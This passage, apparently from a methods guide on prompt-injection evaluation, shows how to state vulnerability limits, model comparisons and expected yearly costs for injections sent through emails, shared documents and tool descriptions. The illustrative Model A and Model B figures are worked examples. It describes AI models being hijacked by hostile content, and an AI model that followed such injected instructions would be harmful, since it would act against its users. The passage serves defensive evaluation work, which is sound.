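- Limit: "An attacker who can only send emails succeeds against Model A in fewer than 5% of such scenarios, within three tries."
- Comparison: "Model A is safer than Model B against an attacker who uses either emails or shared documents, but Model B is safer against one who uses tool descriptions."
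- Expected harm: "With the attacks our office expects, successful injections would cost about $6,800 a year with Model A and $14,800 with Model B."

The 15% in the vulnerability sentence is the lower confidence bound for tool descriptions, corrected for picking the worst of three channels. The limit sentence covers only people who send emails. For colleagues who can also edit shared documents, the evaluator could claim a limit of 12%, but not 5%.

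The cost estimate assumes 200 attacks a year through email, 10 a year through shared documents, and one every two years through a tool description, with up to three tries per attack. A successful attack costs $1,000 through an email or document and $20,000 through a tool description. For Model A, the expected yearly cost is 200 × 2% × $1,000 = $4,000 from emails, $800 from documents and $2,000 from tool descriptions.

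Model A's total could be anywhere from $4,200 to $11,400 because of uncertainty about the email rate alone. Errors in the attack counts could matter even more. Ten times as many malicious tool descriptions would add $18,000 to Model A's total and $10,800 to Model B's, cutting Model A's advantage from $8,000 to $800. Neither estimate includes attacks through the untested channels.
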